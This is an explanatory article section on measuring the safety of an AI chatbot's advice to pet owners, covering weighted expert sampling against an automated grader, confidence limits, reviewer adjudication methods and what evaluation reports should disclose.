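| | Replies | Read by vets | Found unsafe | Each one stands for | Estimated unsafe in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 300 | 158 | 2 replies | 316 |
| Passed | 9,400 | 300 | 7 | 31.3 replies | 219 |

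The weighted estimate is 535 unsafe replies, or 5.4%. Of these, the grader caught an estimated 316 and missed 219, a sensitivity of 59%. Without the weights, the unsafe rate would appear to be 27.5% (165/600) and the grader's sensitivity 96% (158/165).

The vets can't read only the flagged replies, because they also found seven dangerous ones in their sample of replies that the grader passed. Scaled up to all the passed replies, those seven represent about 219 dangerous replies that would otherwise reach owners, though with so few found, the true number could be from about 110 to 450. If the main aim is a precise overall rate, about four out of five reviews should go to replies that the grader passed. If the aim is to stop dangerous replies, the vets should read all 600 flagged ones first.

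In an extreme case from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, the grader found no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. No formula can calculate that number from a flag rate of zero.

The team can also choose answers without using the grader's verdicts. To find more unsafe answers, Afrasyab picked 72 from questions with missing information and from prompts that pushed the chatbot to commit to an answer. Clinicians could judge 66 of them, and a majority judged six unsafe. This method avoids favouring answers the grader is good at catching, but a forced answer may be easier to recognise as unsafe than an ordinary one. The planted-error tests described earlier have a similar weakness.

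### Zero harmful replies in 300

Suppose vets read 300 random replies and find none harmful. The upper 95% limit for the true rate is then about 3/300, or 1%, because if 1% of all replies were harmful, a sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time. The company can fairly claim that the rate is probably below 1%, but that could still mean up to 100 harmful replies in 10,000. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the vets would have to read about 3,000 replies without finding a harmful one.

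The limit of 1% also assumes that the vets recognise every harmful reply. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 2%. Both limits apply to the whole mixture of questions. If only 15 of the 300 owners wrote about an emergency, zero harmful replies among those 15 is compatible with a rate of up to 18% in emergencies. A sample full of questions about diet and fleas therefore provides very little evidence about the safety of replies in emergencies, such as a cat with a urinary blockage.

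### Vote, discussion or senior adjudicator

Adjudication, the settling of disagreements, usually takes one of three forms:

| Method | Useful when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Reviewers make different mistakes | Two vets outvote the one who noticed the danger |
| Discussion | Somebody overlooked a sentence or a fact | The most confident vet wins, and the disagreement disappears |
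| Senior adjudicator | The dispute needs specialist knowledge | One person's strictness decides every close case |

Nobody seems to have compared all three on the same set of medical advice, but Afrasyab's results show that the voting rule matters. Of the 66 answers that clinicians could judge, six were unsafe by majority vote and eight if one clinician's verdict was enough. For safety, one "unsafe" verdict should at least send a reply to an adjudicator.

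Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give some evidence on whether a third opinion improves accuracy. For their test, MedEvalArena, five physicians answered 90 multiple-choice exam questions. On the 30 questions that only one physician answered, 22 answers were correct (73%). On the 60 that two physicians answered, with a third settling disagreements, 55 were correct (92%). Adjudication may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets contained different questions.

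A fairer comparison uses only the 60 double-rated questions. The two physicians agreed on whether the answer was right or wrong in 41 cases and split on 19, with an AC1 of 0.50. If AC1 was calculated from those right/wrong labels, one physician alone was correct about 76% of the time, and the third opinion raised that to 92%. These figures also imply that the third physician was right on all 19 disputed questions, when someone right 76% of the time would be expected to get about 14, so a repeat would probably show a smaller gain. The physicians were also answering exam questions with a known answer, which is a different task from judging whether a reply is safe.

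In a separate step, Prem and colleagues had one other physician review the 17 questions that the panel had flagged as possibly inaccurate or illogical. This physician, who had access to the AI search tool OpenEvidence, judged the original answer correct every time. Those judgments may be right, but nobody checked them, so a reader can't tell whether all 17 flags were false alarms or the physician tended to side with the answer key.

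Discussion can produce agreement whether or not anyone has found the right answer. Bokov and colleagues had language models play specialists who reviewed a shared report, objected to it and voted again after revisions. Of 1,836 reports disputed in the first round, 96% ended with a unanimous vote. Some of the revisions may well have answered the objections, and human panels may behave differently, but a final vote of five to nil doesn't show whether the panel disagreed at first.

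A sensible compromise is to let the vets show each other sentences and facts they overlooked, then have each vet rate the reply again privately. A specialist can settle any remaining medical disputes. If the vets still disagree about a question such as when to mention euthanasia, the team should report the disagreement rather than force a verdict.

### When the grader or the chatbot changes

The team can evaluate a new grader without new expert ratings by running it on the replies that vets have already rated and calculating its error rates. Evaluating a new chatbot is more expensive because vets have to rate some of its replies too.

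Suppose the company launches a second chatbot, and the grader also flags 6% of its replies. With the old error rates, the corrected unsafe rate would again be 5.3%. But if the new chatbot writes longer replies and the grader catches only 40% of the unsafe ones, the true rate is 0.03 / 0.37, or 8.1%. A grader in Afrasyab's study also treated chatbots differently. The unsafe rate that GPT-5.4-nano gave Gemini 3.5 Flash was 54 percentage points higher than a second grader's, but the two graders' rates for Grok 4.3 differed by only about 5 points.

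Reusing a grader's error rates across models can even rank them in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology exam questions, where Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One grader's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader was much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's. The weighted form of prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. When graders are this poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most appealing result.

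### What a report should disclose

Fiedler recommends that reports state whether a score is corrected, how the expert labels were used, and how often the grader errs in each direction, all with confidence intervals. Li, Akhtar and colleagues, who reviewed model grading in healthcare, add the grader's exact version, the dates of use and its settings. Neither list is specific to advice for pet owners. For the invented evaluation, a report could look like this:

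| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Questions and replies | 10,000 replies to dog and cat owners, 5% about emergencies, one reply per question |
| Expert sample | 300 flagged and 300 passed replies, random within each group, with weights |
| Reviewers | Six vets, their experience and any ties to the company, two vets per reply |
| Agreement | Two-by-two table for each criterion, from before any discussion |
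| Adjudication | The method, the number of disputes and the number left unresolved |
| Grader | Exact version, dates, settings and full instructions |
| Grader's errors | Counts of missed and falsely flagged replies, for each criterion and chatbot |
| Result | 6% flagged, 5.4% unsafe after reweighting, interval about 4% to 8% |
| Dangerous replies | The number, with examples and what could have happened |

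Several of these rows would be blank for many published studies. Of the 49 studies in Li, Akhtar and colleagues' review, 13 involved no human experts, and those that involved experts had a median of three. Forty percent didn't publish the grader's instructions, and six didn't give the experts' credentials.

If space is short, the raw counts are the most important thing to report, because readers can use them to redo the correction. "Our chatbot is 94% safe" could mean that vets judged 94% of a random sample safe, or that a grader that misses two in five dangerous replies flagged 6%. Afrasyab's study, which the author's own company funded, sets a good example by offering its files on reasonable request, and Afrasyab plans to put them in a public archive when the paper is published. The files include the clinicians' individual ratings and the excluded batch, so readers can check how excluding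 it affects the results.
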